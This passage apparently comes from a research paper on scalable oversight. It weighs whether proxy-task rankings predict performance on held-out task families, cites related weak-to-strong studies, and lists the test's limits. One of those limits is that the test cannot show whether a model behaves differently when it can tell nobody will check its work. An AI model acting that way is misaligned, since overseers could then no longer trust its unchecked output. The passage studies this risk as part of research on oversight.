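| Middle | 15 of 20 | 0.02 |
| Far | 11 of 20 | 0.41 |

A developer with these results could use the ranking for tasks similar to those it was based on, but would have no reason to trust it for very different tasks. If predictions failed even for similar task families, that would seriously weaken the case for using proxies.

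Baek and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers. They predicted accuracy from unlabelled images, then compared the predictions with the labels. Wen and colleagues' search for weak-to-strong methods includes a very small test of this kind for oversight. The better of their two chat ideas also did better on maths and code, but random guessing would predict both results correctly one time in four.

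Even a large version of this test would leave out uncheckable tasks, because every hidden family needs labels in the end, so the selection argument still applies to the whole plot. An uncheckable task might be farther away than any family tested, or differ in a way that the distance measure doesn't cover, such as people never having learned from their mistakes on it. The hidden labels would also contain any mistakes that experts share. The test also can't show how a model would behave if it could tell that nobody could check its work, since somebody can check the work in every family.
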